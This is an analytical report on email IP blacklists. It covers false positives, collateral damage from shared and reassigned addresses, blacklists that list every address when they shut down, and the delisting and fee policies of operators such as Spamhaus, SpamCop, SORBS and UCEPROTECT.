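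The results for SORBS are the most robust. Its false positive rate stayed between 9.2% and 10.6% at every SpamAssassin threshold from 4.0 to 6.0. Spamhaus's rate jumped from 0.6% to 4.0% when the threshold rose by half a point, so its low figure depends on how SpamAssassin labelled a group of borderline messages. All of these measurements come from one network in 2008, and the ranking of the lists may be quite different today.

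### How an innocent sender gets listed

An IP address can stay on a blacklist after the spammer who used it has left and someone else has acquired it. Ursin (2016), in *We bought a /22 and +400 IPs are listed in SORBS*, quotes José Manuel Giner, who had bought four blocks of 256 addresses in November 2016. The previous owner had apparently used them for spam between 2013 and 2015, and more than 400 were still on the SORBS blacklist. The operator removed them after Giner contacted it. Ursin had already stopped using SORBS because almost all the mail it blocked on his servers was legitimate.

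In their 2012 guidelines for blacklist operators, Lewis and Sergeant say that in their experience some automated lists become less accurate as the last sighting of abuse gets older. That makes sense, since over time the address may change hands or its owner may fix an infected computer.

Sharing an IP address causes a different problem, because innocent and guilty senders use it at the same time. Many blacklist operators run spamtraps, email addresses that no real person uses and spammers pick up from web pages. When mail from a server reaches enough traps, the operator lists the server. If that server belongs to a large email provider, the listing also affects every other customer whose mail passes through it.

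In 2008, SORBS listed six Gmail servers that were sending a lot of legitimate mail to the academic network. Sinha and colleagues sent test messages through three webmail services and found that Yahoo and AOL put the customer's own address in the message header, while Gmail did not. A blacklist operator could therefore list a single Yahoo customer, but with Gmail it had to list the whole server or leave it alone. This may be why SORBS listed the servers, though Sinha and colleagues stress that they do not know its reason.

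Large shared servers still end up on blacklists. A support note from WebTitan, a company that sells email filters, *Office365 IP range -40.107.0.0/16- is on bl.spamcop.net's blocklist*, describes a period when SpamCop listed many of the addresses that Microsoft's business customers share. WebTitan's filter checks blacklists before it accepts any part of a message, so a customer who had marked a correspondent as safe would still lose that person's mail. The customer had to stop using SpamCop or exempt Microsoft's whole range.

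Some operators deliberately list a whole range of addresses. If a few addresses in a block send spam, the operator may conclude that the rest will too, perhaps because the network's owner tolerates spammers. A business that rents an address in that block is then listed even if it has never sent spam. Lewis and Sergeant accept this practice because some administrators want an aggressive list, but they require operators to disclose how broad their listings are. They even accept "spite listings" of people who have insulted the operator, provided that the published criteria mention them. Operators don't consider these entries errors, but the senders' mail still bounces.

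Other wrong entries come from faulty data or software. Lewis and Sergeant mention corrupted databases, detection rules that misfire badly, and backups that restore listings the operator had already removed. A sender who completed the removal process may therefore be listed again when a backup is restored.

A correct entry can also cause a wrong block if a subscriber misuses the list. Spamhaus gets complaints from people whose own email provider rejects their outgoing messages because their address is on a Spamhaus list. Spamhaus calls this a misuse of its lists, which are meant for judging mail from outside. Removing the entry would not fix the provider's configuration and could let spam through elsewhere.

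### How many people share a listed address?

The best evidence on reused addresses comes from a study that covers more than email. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, examined 151 public lists of addresses associated with spam, malware, attacks on websites and other abuse. The lists, collected over 83 days in 2019 and 2020, contained about 2.2 million addresses.

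The team searched BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, for addresses that several people were using at once. If two BitTorrent programs with different identifiers replied from the same address at the same time, the address had at least two users. Such sharing usually means a router or internet provider is using network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address.

The researchers used records from RIPE Atlas, a project that places small measuring devices in homes and offices, to find addresses that pass from one user to another. When a device's address changed about once a day, they treated the surrounding block of 256 addresses as regularly reassigned by the provider. The table shows what they found on the lists.

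| | Shared through NAT | Reassigned about daily |
|---|---|---|
| Listed addresses found | 29,700 | 22,700 |
| Share of the 151 lists with at least one | 60% | 53% |
| Average time on a list | 10 days | 3 days |
| Removed within two days | 60% | 77.5% |

Listed addresses stayed on a list for nine days on average. Entries for reassigned addresses tended to disappear sooner, but three days is still too long for an address that changes hands daily. Some reused addresses stayed on a list for at least the full 44 days of the longer collection period.

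About 69% of the listed NAT addresses had only two detectable users, and fewer than 3% had ten or more, with a maximum of 78. These user counts are minimums because the method misses everyone who does not use BitTorrent. But Ramanathan and colleagues counted everyone a listing could affect, whether or not a subscriber had blocked them, and at least one user of each address had presumably done something to get it listed.

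They also surveyed 65 network operators, of whom 85% used outside lists and 59% used lists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered questions about address reuse, 76% thought that reassigned addresses made the lists less accurate, and 56% thought the same of NAT run by internet providers.

People blocked because of someone else's behavior can do little about it. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) describes people who could not reach websites hosted by Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company, because someone else using their shared IP address had got it listed. Cloudflare advised them to restart their device or ask their internet provider for a new address. Some users can't get or afford a new address, and when one does switch, the old address passes to the next customer still listed.

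### Addresses with hundreds or thousands of users

A maximum of 78 users now looks far too low. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) studies the access logs of a content delivery network, a company that serves web pages from servers around the world. Its main results come from one week in July 2025.

The method relies on the fact that a single household's web traffic is irregular, while the traffic of many households together rises and falls smoothly over the day. For each address, the researchers used a Fourier transform to split the hourly number of requests into waves of different frequencies. They called an address "massively shared" if it passed two tests:

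- the strongest wave had a period of 24 hours;
- the three strongest waves, added together, reproduced the original pattern with an R² above 0.7, which means that they accounted for more than 70% of its variation.

Combined traffic from households known to have their own addresses consistently passed the second test once it included about 75 households.

Fewer than 2% of active IPv4 addresses, the older and scarcer type, were massively shared, but they produced more than 40% of IPv4 traffic. Their share ranged from 25% to 54% across individual countries. Most of this traffic came from ordinary internet providers, and 14% came from cloud companies, largely through proxy services that hide their customers' own addresses. The share of traffic from shared addresses rose over the study period, from January 2024 to October 2025.

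Hsu and colleagues did not check any of these addresses against a blacklist, so their results show how much harm a wrong listing could do but not how often wrong listings happen. Most people's email leaves through a provider's mail server, so a listing for their home IP address matters less for email than for websites. Because users are concentrated behind some addresses, error rates per address are hard to interpret. If 1% of a list's entries are wrong, the errors might affect a handful of people or a whole town, depending on which addresses they are.

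A technical proposal published in May 2026 would let network operators announce which of their address ranges are shared. Blacklist operators could then treat those ranges more cautiously, but Hsu and colleagues say it is unclear how many networks will take part.

### Contrary evidence from websites

Websites share IP addresses too, but in *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade*, Hoang, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2020) concluded that the best blacklists of addresses had improved and caused "minimal collateral damage". They ran daily lookups from nine countries for two weeks in 2019 to find the addresses of 8.6 million domains, and compared these with five lists from FireHOL, a firewall project that combines other organisations' lists. Almost half of the listed addresses that appeared in their data hosted only one domain, and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100.

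This result suggests that not every blocked address takes down many innocent websites. It also matters that these lists came from careful sources, including Spamhaus. But the result counts addresses, and most websites share an address with others. In the same data, 70.5% of IPv4 addresses hosted a single domain, while only 17.5% of domains had an IPv4 address to themselves.

Suppose 95 of 100 blocked addresses host two websites each and the other five host 200 each. Then 5% of the addresses hold 84% of the blocked websites (1,000 of 1,190). Hoang and colleagues also measured only how many domains shared an address. They did not check whether any of the blocked domains were harmless, so they would count no collateral damage if a website with its own address was wrongly listed.

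Cloudflare argues that blocking websites by IP address is like issuing a search warrant for a street address without checking whether it is a family home or a tower block. Cloudflare has an interest in the matter because it hosts very many websites on shared addresses. But an operator does need to know how many people use the particular address it is about to list, and the average doesn't show that.

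### When a blacklist lists everyone

So far the errors have concerned particular addresses. A malfunction at the operator can block all of them at once.

The registration of spamcop.net expired on 31 January 2021. According to TechRadar's *Cisco antispam tool blocks thousands of emails following domain registration blunder*, the domain then led to a parking service, a company that shows placeholder pages on unused domains. Mail servers kept looking up senders there, and every lookup now returned the parking service's address, even for senders not on the blacklist. Many servers treated this as a listing and rejected the message.

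They did so because their software treated any answer as "listed" without checking the address returned. A genuine listing returns an address beginning with 127, but the parking service returned an ordinary one. Lewis and Sergeant had warned nine years earlier that many mail servers skip this check. They add that popular blacklists have tens of thousands of subscribers, few of whom monitor whether the list is working properly.

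SpamCop's owner soon renewed the domain, and the blacklist-monitoring service HetrixTools (2021) reported normal answers again on 1 February. *SpamCop RBL blocking emails* (2021), by the security company Sophos, warned that the wrong answers could persist until other DNS servers had updated. Sophos had included SpamCop in a default group of blacklists in its products, so some of its customers may have lost mail because of a list they had never chosen. Sophos told customers to remove SpamCop from their settings temporarily.

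How much mail a subscriber lost depended on how it used the list. A server that rejected every listed sender would have refused all mail, while SpamAssassin's points system would probably have let most legitimate mail through.

SpamCop's failure was an accident, but other operators have deliberately listed the entire internet when they shut down. The blacklist rbl.iprange.net went offline on 1 January 2018, and its owner announced online that it would mark every address as listed to force administrators to stop using it. One mail administrator woke up to many complaints about bounced messages. His server appeared as listed in the blacklist's DNS records but not on its own lookup page.

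An operator who closes a blacklist has an understandable motive for listing every address. Thousands of servers may go on querying the blacklist for years, and the operator has to pay for the traffic. Nobody notices if the operator empties the list, so the queries continue, but subscribers notice within hours if it lists everyone. However, the people whose mail bounces are mostly senders who never chose the blacklist, and they have to persuade someone else's administrator to stop using it.

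Restrictions on who may use a free list can have a similar effect. Spamhaus blocks queries from Microsoft's network because Microsoft's default settings hide which organisation is sending them, so Spamhaus can't enforce its limits on free use. It made a similar change for Oracle's network in 2026 and warned users there that they could lose some or all of their email after 15 April unless they changed their settings. Presumably, their mail servers could also mistake a refused query for a listing.

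### Rules for closing a blacklist

Lewis and Sergeant's guidelines forbid operators to close a blacklist by listing the entire internet. They also set out what an operator should do instead:

- Announce the closure on the blacklist's website, mailing lists and similar places, preferably at least a month ahead.
- Signal through the blacklist's test entries that it no longer works.
- Stop the flow of queries without redirecting it to an unrelated party's servers.
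- Keep the domain registered indefinitely, so that a new owner cannot list everyone, whether by accident or out of malice.

They suggest pointing the blacklist's domain at name servers that do not exist. A mail server that queries the blacklist gets no answer, waits, and then carries on without it. Delivery slows, which should prompt the administrator to investigate, but no message bounces.

Subscribers can protect themselves with two test queries. A working blacklist of addresses conventionally lists 127.0.0.2 and must never list 127.0.0.1.

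| State of the blacklist | 127.0.0.2 | 127.0.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Listed | Not listed |
| Listing every address | Listed | Listed |
| Empty | Not listed | Not listed |

A mail server would have been largely safe from the failures at SpamCop and rbl.iprange.net if it had run both queries every few minutes and ignored the blacklist whenever the result differed from the first row. In SpamCop's case, checking that every answer began with 127 would also have been enough. A deployer could test a shared AI classifier in much the same way, by regularly sending it one text it should always block and one it should never block.

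### How SORBS closed

SORBS ended more quietly. Michelle Sullivan founded it in Australia in 2001, and it later passed to the security companies GFI and then Proofpoint. Techzine's *Proofpoint discontinues anti-spam service SORBS* (2024) reports that it had 200,000 users at its peak. Proofpoint confirmed in a statement quoted in *Status of dnsbl.sorbs.net* (2024) that it had decommissioned SORBS on 5 June 2024 and that the service no longer contained reputation data.

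Sullivan's notice, reproduced in *SORBS is gone* (2024), said that Proofpoint was retiring SORBS "effective immediately(ish)". Proofpoint would first empty the lists, then move the domain within a few weeks to special servers for decommissioned services. On 6 June, the lists were empty, and HetrixTools (2024) told some of its customers that SORBS had delisted their addresses. Two days later, it learned that the lists were empty because SORBS was being retired.

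heise online's *Blocked out* gives a slightly different account, in which the servers stopped answering queries altogether. Either way, a mail server that still used SORBS would have let messages through, though perhaps after a delay. Nobody's legitimate mail bounced because of the closure, and every wrong entry on SORBS stopped having any effect.

Subscribers did lose part of their spam filter. In the 2008 measurements, 6.8% of the spam and 8.5% of the legitimate mail came from senders that SORBS listed and the other two larger lists did not. A server that rejected mail from senders on any of the three lists would probably have been better off without SORBS then, though that may have changed by 2024.

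Proofpoint thus followed the most important rule, but it gave subscribers almost no warning, whereas Jigsaw gave Perspective API's customers many months. SORBS itself had given more warning in an earlier crisis, which it survived, when it lost its hosting at the University of Queensland. *SORBS status shutting down or for sale* (2009) reproduces the notice of 22 June in which Sullivan announced that SORBS would close in 28 days unless she found a buyer or a new host.

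After SORBS closed in 2024, mail administrators worried that spammers would try to acquire its domain. A spammer who controlled it could list every address, or only those of competitors and particular victims, and affect any mail server still using SORBS. This is why the guidelines tell operators to keep paying for a blacklist's domain after shutting the list down.

### Purging doubtful entries after a fault

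When part of a blacklist breaks, the operator has to decide what to do with entries that may be wrong. Lewis and Sergeant advise operators to be ready to delete them in bulk, and report that many operators remove even slightly doubtful ones. They also advise operators to take steps to prevent a repeat and to tell subscribers about the fault on the blacklist's website. One popular blacklist, which they do not name, switches off the faulty detector, deletes every entry the detector added and publishes a short explanation.

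SORBS once emptied all its lists. VandenBrink covered complaints about the blacklist for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a site where security specialists report current problems. One reader commented that SORBS was listing several of his permanently assigned addresses as temporary ones. Sullivan replied that people had reported a corrupted database. She had found no evidence of that, but had emptied the lists "to be safe" and expected to finish checking within 24 hours.

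Emptying a blacklist lets more spam through, but usually only for a while. An automated list will add an active spammer again as soon as fresh spam reaches its traps, whereas a wrongly listed business can't undo its entry by itself. Suppose a faulty detector has added 10,000 addresses, 2,000 of them innocent. If the operator deletes them all, the innocent senders can deliver mail again once old answers expire from subscribers' caches, and the working detectors can relist most of the 8,000 spammers over the following days. If the operator keeps the entries until someone has reviewed each one, the innocent senders must wait for a review that takes more than 800 hours of work at five minutes per entry.

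To delete only the doubtful entries, an operator must know which detector added each one and when. Lewis and Sergeant recommend recording this for every listing and publishing as much of the record as possible without revealing the spamtraps. Without that record, the operator must either empty the whole list, as Sullivan did, or leave the errors in place until the people affected complain.

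## Delisting rules of email blacklist operators and how they worked

When a detector fails, the operator decides which entries to purge. Otherwise, the listed party must ask for removal or wait for the entry to expire, and operators have set very different rules for both.

Four needs matter when comparing these rules. Innocent senders want to get off the list quickly, while the operator wants to keep spammers from getting off the same way. Bystanders who share an address or a provider with the offender need a way to get delisted that doesn't depend on the offender. The operator also needs subscribers, especially large mail providers, because a listing blocks spam only if mail servers check it.

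### Negotiating with MAPS

The list that Paul Vixie helped start in 1997 became known as the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL) and was run by the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000) describes the RBL as a kind of group boycott. MAPS listed internet providers that it thought were helping spammers, for example by hosting websites that spam advertised or by running open relays, which are mail servers that let strangers disguise where a message came from. Subscribers could then drop all mail to and from a listed provider.

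To get off the list, a provider had to convince MAPS that it had changed or soon would. Netcom was on the list for more than a month around the start of 1998, and many of its customers had their mail bounce with a cryptic error message, according to *Netcom Escapes Anti-Spam Blackhole* (1998).

In June 1998, a support employee at MSN, Microsoft's internet service, told a customer whose mail was blocked that MSN could do nothing, because only the system that had set the block could remove it. The employee suggested logging off and on again to get a new address. Someone copied the reply to NANOG, a mailing list for North American network operators.

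Vixie took MSN off the list that month and said MSN had given in. Anderson (1998), in *RBL Update*, doubted this because Vixie had given no date by which MSN would close its relays, and thought MAPS might have backed down instead. He also asked Vixie to announce any such listing on NANOG beforehand, so that people could tell him not to go ahead.

Later that year, Vixie considered blacklisting Network Solutions, which registered internet domains and had no competitors yet. Its customers had no reliable way to leave its marketing list. After he met David Holtzman in Washington, the company planned to make opting out easier, so he dropped the idea. He hoped the change would come before the next mailing, but he had no promise of that.

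In a message that Anderson quoted, Vixie also wrote that MAPS had listed several of AOL's mail servers in its first six months and that AOL had behaved very well ever since. Blacklisting could apparently change how even the largest providers behaved, though most of the evidence for this is Vixie's own account.

Smaller companies may have had more trouble getting their complaints heard. In November 1998 the owner of BBS Press Service, a web host with more than 5,000 clients, complained that MAPS had listed his company after he refused to take down the websites of two clients who had advertised them with spam. His lawyers had told him that removing the sites could get him sued. He said a MAPS volunteer had hung up on him, and his email to Vixie bounced because Vixie's own server used the list. *Best Practices for Being Permanently Added to the RBL* (Black, 1998) reproduced the complaint to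 make fun of it, mainly because the owner had also threatened to sue every subscriber.

Nobody has confirmed the owner's story, and one host's complaint does not show that MAPS favoured large companies. But a removal process that depends on phone calls and goodwill gives a listed party little to cite if the operator stops answering. MAPS delisted at least one web host, Media3, as part of a legal settlement in 2001, according to Internet News' *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* (2001).

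MAPS's influence also depended on how many mail servers used the list. By 2001 it required subscribers to pay or at least sign a contract, because free use was straining its resources. A former MAPS employee pointed out in Spam Resource's *Ramblings about MAPS and RBL* (2001) that this would reduce the number of subscribers, which would give listed companies less reason to change their ways. Lewis and Sergeant say the 1997 list had a major effect on spammers who used fixed addresses, but that spammers adapted by sending their mail through other people's badly secured servers.

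### Removal through the provider: the Spamhaus SBL

Later operators published more definite rules. The table compares four lists.

| List | Who can start a removal | What the operator requires | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | The internet provider responsible for the address | An end to the abuse, and an account of how it ended | No published limit | Free |
| SpamCop | Nobody needs to ask | No new reports | At most 24 hours after the last report | Free |
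| Abusix | Anyone with an account | A confirmed email address | Immediate | Free |
| UCEPROTECT Level 1 | Nobody needs to ask | No new abuse | 7 days | Free, or a fee for faster removal |

The SBL's process is the closest to MAPS's. Spamhaus staff investigate spammers and companies that knowingly host them, and add the entries by hand. According to Spamhaus (2024), they then email the responsible network a link to the reasons for the listing. A sender whose mail bounces because of the listing also gets a link.

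The sender cannot ask Spamhaus for removal directly. According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, the administrator of a listed server must fix the problem permanently and explain the fix to their provider's abuse desk. If the provider agrees that the problem is solved, it sends the removal request to Spamhaus, which always wants to know how the problem was solved. If the customer is a spammer with a dedicated server, the provider would typically have to disconnect the server, clear the customer's entries from its directory records, and stop accepting the customer's mail.

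Spamhaus rebuilds the SBL every five minutes, so corrections spread quickly once it approves a removal request. Approval is slower, and Palisade's *Email blocklist · The Spamhaus Project* notes that Spamhaus publishes no fixed processing time. *Blacklist*, by Word to the Wise, a consultancy that has helped dozens of companies get off the SBL, warns that removal can require significant changes to how a company does business.

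This strictness makes sense because a deliberate spammer would request removal every day, whereas a provider that vouches for a spammer risks further listings of its own network. The provider is also the only party that can disconnect the customer. In an exchange with Pitcock (*Request Spamhaus contact*, 2011), Jeffrey Lyon of the hosting company Black Lotus said that he wouldn't shut down a website just because someone complained by email, but that a Spamhaus listing was sufficient. Pitcock objected that such a policy was designed only to avoid listings.

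Lyon's own dispute with Spamhaus ended that same evening. A member of the Spamhaus team contacted him after the public request, and they agreed on what each side would do, according to a message from Lyon that Pitcock quoted. The quick resolution depended on someone at Spamhaus noticing a thread on a mailing list.

This procedure is hardest on bystanders. Suppose a small business rents a server in a range that Spamhaus has listed because of another customer. If the provider won't act, the business can't file a removal request itself. Spamhaus also won't accept requests to remove the business's address from its other lists until the provider has resolved the SBL listing. The business can move to another provider or ask each recipient's mail administrator for an exception.

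Spamhaus makes the final decision on every SBL removal. Warmy, a company that sells email testing, says a contested listing can go to a European Review Team, which would at least mean someone else looks at the case. Spamhaus also keeps money out of the decision. It never charges for removal and gives consultants no special treatment. Spamhaus Technology, the company that sells the data, doesn't control what goes on the lists.

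Swindlers have found a way to make money from removals. Word to the Wise describes a company that copied several blacklists, relabelled them as its own and offered to delist senders for a fee. Paying the fee removed a sender from the copied lists but not from the originals.

### Automatic expiry: SpamCop

SpamCop's procedure doesn't require contacting anyone. Software scores each address using spam reports from users and spam caught by SpamCop's spamtraps. Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, reproduces the rules.

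A report counts four times as much if the mail has only just arrived as it does after 48 hours. In between, its weight falls in a straight line. For mail that is h hours old, up to 48,

weight = 4 − 3h/48

so a report about day-old mail has a weight of 2.5. SpamCop ignores mail more than a week old. It gives extra weight to spamtraps by multiplying the number of trap reports by 5 if there are fewer than six, and squaring it otherwise. With two trap reports and three from users, an address scores (2 × 5) + 3 = 13. With seven trap reports and three from users, it scores 7² + 3 = 52. SpamCop compares the score with the address's reputation points, and its staff adjust the threshold by hand.

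SpamCop never lists an address because of a single report. If an address has only two reports, SpamCop delists it within 12 hours of when the most recent reported message was sent. It removes any address after 24 hours without a report, whatever the address's score. Someone who buys an address from a spammer therefore waits at most a day. By contrast, the addresses that José Manuel Giner inherited from a spammer had stayed on SORBS for at least a year.

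Expiry helps much less when people share a server with a spammer. As long as some customers of a large mail service send spam, new reports will keep arriving, and the server can be relisted each time its listing expires. This can also happen to a server with a harmless but persistent fault. For example, some mail servers accept a message first and send a rejection notice afterwards. Spammers forge the sender's address, so the notice may go to a spamtrap, and SpamCop will list the server that sent it. The server will keep being relisted until the administrator changes its settings.

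A short expiry also helps spammers who rotate between addresses. Suppose a spammer can use an address for one day before it gets listed. With a 24-hour expiry, two addresses are enough to send spam every day, because each comes off the list by the time the other is listed. With UCEPROTECT's seven-day expiry, the spammer needs eight addresses. Longer listings make spamming more expensive, but they also make an innocent new owner of a listed address wait longer.

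SpamCop accepts disputes through a form on its website, but there may be little room for human judgement. Talos, the Cisco security group that runs SpamCop, has a separate reputation system for IP addresses. According to Talos' *IP reputation recovery*, an address in that system can take from a few hours to just over a week to recover, and staff have very little influence over the result.

SpamCop warns that its list is aggressive and "often errs on the side of blocking mail". It advises subscribers to tag suspicious messages and divert them to another folder rather than reject them, and to keep a list of senders they want to hear from. SpamCop therefore relies on subscribers to limit the harm from its mistakes, but some don't follow the advice.

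One critic of SpamCop's accuracy later changed his mind. SpamCop had repeatedly listed servers he ran, which sent confirmation messages to people who had signed up for newsletters, because of what he calls "really bad math" about mail volume. In *Spamcop BL* (2007), he reports checking the list against his own mail for about 74 days. It flagged 49% of 316,348 spam messages and none of 4,999 wanted ones. Spamhaus's combined list, ZEN, flagged 81% of the spam and five of the wanted messages.

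He would have seen about 115 errors at the 2.3% false positive rate that Sinha and colleagues found a year later. The most likely explanation is that the two collections of mail were very different. His wanted mail may have come mostly from well-run senders, while theirs had been classified by SpamAssassin. Neither result shows how much the 24-hour rule contributed to SpamCop's accuracy.

### Self-service removal and relisting

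The Composite Blocking List (CBL) targeted infected computers rather than individual spammers. Its operators watched connections to large mail systems, including some that existed only to attract spam, and listed IP addresses that behaved like infected machines. They accepted no outside reports, so nobody could get a competitor listed by complaining. According to Mailgun, they listed only single addresses, never ranges, and tried to avoid listing real mail servers that sent occasional spam.

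To get an IP address off the Composite Blocklist (CBL), its owner looked it up on the list's website. *Delisting and IP Lookups from Common Blacklist*, a guide the hosting firm Hostek wrote for its customers, says the page offered a removal button depending on how often the address had been listed. Without a button, the owner had to follow the page's suggestions first. Spamhaus retired the CBL as a separate list in January 2021, but its data remain in the Exploits Blocklist (XBL), as Spamhaus' *Update for Composite Blocklist (CBL) Users* (2020) announced.

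Abusix, another blacklist operator, has an even simpler procedure. Its *Lookup and Delisting Overview FAQ* promises free, immediate removal to anyone who opens an account and confirms an email address. Subscribers who query the list online see the change at once, and those who download copies see it within about five minutes. Abusix requires the account because anonymous removals attracted abuse, a risk that makes operators hesitate to offer removal this easily. Entries also expire, usually 5.2 days after the last sign of trouble.

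Lewis and Sergeant argue for removing addresses without any investigation, which they call a "no questions asked" policy. As with purging doubtful entries, fast detectors soon relist real offenders, so a wrong removal does little harm, while innocent senders get relief immediately. Most lists are also so large that a few addresses make no real difference to how much spam they stop. The policy also prevents many disputes between operators and listed companies.

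How well a delisting rule works depends heavily on the detectors. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 removal requests, 700 from offenders and 300 from innocent senders.

| Policy | Hours that offenders are wrongly off the list | Hours that innocent senders are wrongly on it |
|---|---|---|
| Review each request, taking 48 hours | 0 | 14,400 |
| Remove at once, detectors need 1 hour | 700 | 0 |
| Remove at once, detectors need 30 days | 504,000 | 0 |

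Spam and blocked mail aren't equally harmful, and real reviewers make mistakes. With fast detectors, immediate removal is still better than review unless an hour of one offender's spam does more than about 20 times as much harm as an hour of one innocent sender's blocked mail. Review is justified with slow detectors if the spam does more than about 3% as much harm.

The example assumes that each offender asks for removal only once. A spammer with a script could ask again after every relisting and stay off the list almost permanently. Lewis and Sergeant therefore recommend limits on the number of requests, longer waits after each one, and new scans of the address. If the operator allows one removal a day and detection takes an hour, the spammer is off the list for one hour in 24, or about 4% of the time. The operator of the popular list they cite limits requests and watches for malicious ones.

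This explains much of the difference between the CBL and the SBL. If the CBL delists a computer that is still infected, it will detect the infection again within hours. A researcher may need weeks to collect evidence that a hosting company knowingly serves spammers, and the company could undo that work with one click if the SBL let it remove its own listing. Word to the Wise similarly argues that different kinds of abuse need different lists with different removal policies.

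### The removal rules in RFC 6471

RFC 6471, by Lewis and Sergeant, sets out how a blacklist operator should handle removals. It distinguishes between what an operator "must" do and what it "should" do unless it has a good reason not to.

- The operator should publish its criteria for listing and removal, and must follow them.
- It should keep an audit trail, a record of how each listing came about.
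- Listings should be temporary and expire unless the reasons for them persist. The operator should periodically review entries that people have added by hand.
- There should be a private way to request removal, at least a web form. The operator must not let its own list block these requests, which is what the owner of BBS Press Service said had happened to him.
- The operator should respond to a request within two days and must respond within seven.
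- The conditions for removal should bear a reasonable relationship to the reasons for listing. Anyone who meets the published conditions should face no additional obstacles.
- The operator must not charge a fee or ask for a donation, either for removal or for faster handling.

The deadlines apply only to the operator's response, so an operator can comply by refusing removal within a week. It can also stop replying once it has told the requester that further discussion won't help. Lewis and Sergeant don't mention review by anyone other than the operator, which is a serious gap when operator and sender disagree about the facts. They recommend that lists without automated removal have more than one administrator, so that requests don't have to wait while one is on holiday.

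The SBL accepts delisting requests only from providers. Lewis and Sergeant allow such restrictions but advise against them in most cases, because checking who is entitled to ask takes too much work. The SBL may be an exception, since Spamhaus already knows which provider is responsible for each address.

Nobody enforces these rules. RFC 6471 is an informational document from a research group, not an internet standard, and it says that it describes a well-managed list rather than prescribing how to run one. Even a rule that uses "must" binds only operators that choose to accept it. The only sanction in the document is its advice that mail administrators not use lists that charge for removal. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) called this advice perhaps the document's most controversial point. Administrators who follow it might give up a useful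 filter to benefit senders they don't know.

### Paying to get off a list

Lewis and Sergeant consider it entirely appropriate to charge subscribers, but they object to charging the listed party, which they say comes dangerously close to a protection racket. They argue that even if the operator is honest, the practice damages the reputation of blacklists in general.

They mention that some operators demanded donations to charity, but don't name the operators. *How to Get Delisted from Email Blacklists*, an unsigned online guide, says that SORBS removed entries for free but asked for a donation for faster removal. The guide is weak evidence of how SORBS applied this rule and for how long.

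Removal from SORBS could be free and still be nearly useless to someone who had inherited a whole block of addresses, because the procedure handled one address at a time. Giner, whose message Ursin quotes, needed more than five minutes on a slow website to open a ticket for a single address. SORBS confirmed that removal within hours, but he had more than 400 addresses to go, which he estimated would take over 30 hours. He opened a ticket asking SORBS to remove all of them, got no reply, and sent a fax. The day after he asked other network operators for help, he reported that an email to SORBS's owner, Proofpoint, had solved the problem.

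UCEPROTECT, a blacklist with three levels, still charges for express removal. Level 1 lists individual IP addresses, for example because they have sent mail to one of UCEPROTECT's spamtraps. According to Palisade's page on UCEPROTECT, these entries expire for free seven days after the last abuse, and the only way to get one removed sooner is to pay.

 The price is steepest for whole networks, which Level 3 covers.

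The usual objection is that the fee rewards mistakes. A spammer can move to a new address, but an innocent business with invoices to send may well pay, so an operator could earn more from wrong listings than from correct ones. Payment is also poor evidence that the abuse has stopped. Cynthia Revström raised the incentive problem in 2021 on a RIPE mailing list for European network operators, and another participant defended small fees for innocent customers who are listed because of a spammer in the same address range. He argued that paying a little is better than having no way to be delisted, which he said was the case with SORBS, and that a fee would give the customer a reason to talk to the hosting provider first.

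He has a point about the bystander's choices, but a free exemption would serve the bystander better. Abusix, for instance, has a "welcome list" for addresses that many customers share, if someone has fixed the problems that caused repeated listings.

UCEPROTECT has a poor reputation for handling complaints too. Bertola, who works for the email software company Open-Xchange, objected in the same period to a page where the operator mocked a woman for complaining about its methods. Listed parties who expect public ridicule have good reason not to complain, which is one argument for the private channel in RFC 6471.

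### Listing a whole network to press its owner

In 2016 Saeed Osali told other members of RIPE that his entire network was on UCEPROTECT's Level 3 blacklist because about 0.2% of its addresses were on the Level 1 blacklist. About 499 of every 500 addresses in the network had done nothing wrong. As he understood the rules, he could get the network delisted by paying roughly 500 euros or by waiting for a week in which none of its addresses sent anything to a spamtrap.

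That condition is much harder for a large network to meet than for a small one. Suppose each address has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a trap in a given week. A network of 500 addresses then has a 95% chance of a clean week (0.9999⁵⁰⁰). A network of 50,000 has less than a 1% chance, although its customers behave no worse.

Another member told Osali to take it as a lesson, since the network's abuse mailbox must have been receiving many complaints long before the listing. The operators' main argument is that a provider earns money from spammers and can ignore complaints from strangers, but can't easily ignore its own paying customers when their mail bounces. Listing ranges also works against spammers who rent many addresses and use each one briefly, because an operator that lists addresses one at a time always acts too late.

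The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig criticized this kind of pressure when MAPS was using it. He called the operators "vigilantes" and wanted people to decide network policy together, in a setting where they could disagree without being punished. Post replied that one could just as well call them activists. He thought uncoordinated choices by many individual networks were a reasonable way to make policy, and better than a single plan for everyone.

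Post's defence applies best to mail administrators, who can stop using a list whenever they like. It applies less well to MSN's customers, who had chosen neither the list nor the relays. It also depends on subscribers knowing what they are choosing, but Spam Resource noted that providers often followed MAPS's advice without reviewing individual listings.

One critic of UCEPROTECT in a discussion at RIPE (2021) said that listing an entire provider may be justified if the provider is lenient about abuse. He objected to UCEPROTECT using criteria so weak that most big European hosting companies ended up on Level 3, and then asking those companies for money.

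Pressure on providers sometimes gets them to act. *Why is My IP Address Blacklisted by UCEPROTECT?*, from the hosting company Contabo, tells customers that the company has made changes to meet UCEPROTECT's new listing policy, even though it has no influence over removal and says the big mail providers don't use the list. Contabo doesn't say what it changed. Like the stories about AOL and Network Solutions, this shows that a provider reacted, but not that people received less spam or that the benefit outweighed the mail bystanders lost.

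### Which lists large mail providers use

Amazon sends email for other companies, many of which share its IP addresses, so it has a strong interest in getting those addresses off any blacklist that major email providers use. AWS's *DNS Blackhole List (DNSBL) FAQs* says that Gmail, Hotmail, AOL and Yahoo seem to recognise only a very small number of highly regarded blacklists, such as those of Spamhaus. When one of Amazon's shared addresses appears on such a list, the company acts immediately to get it removed.

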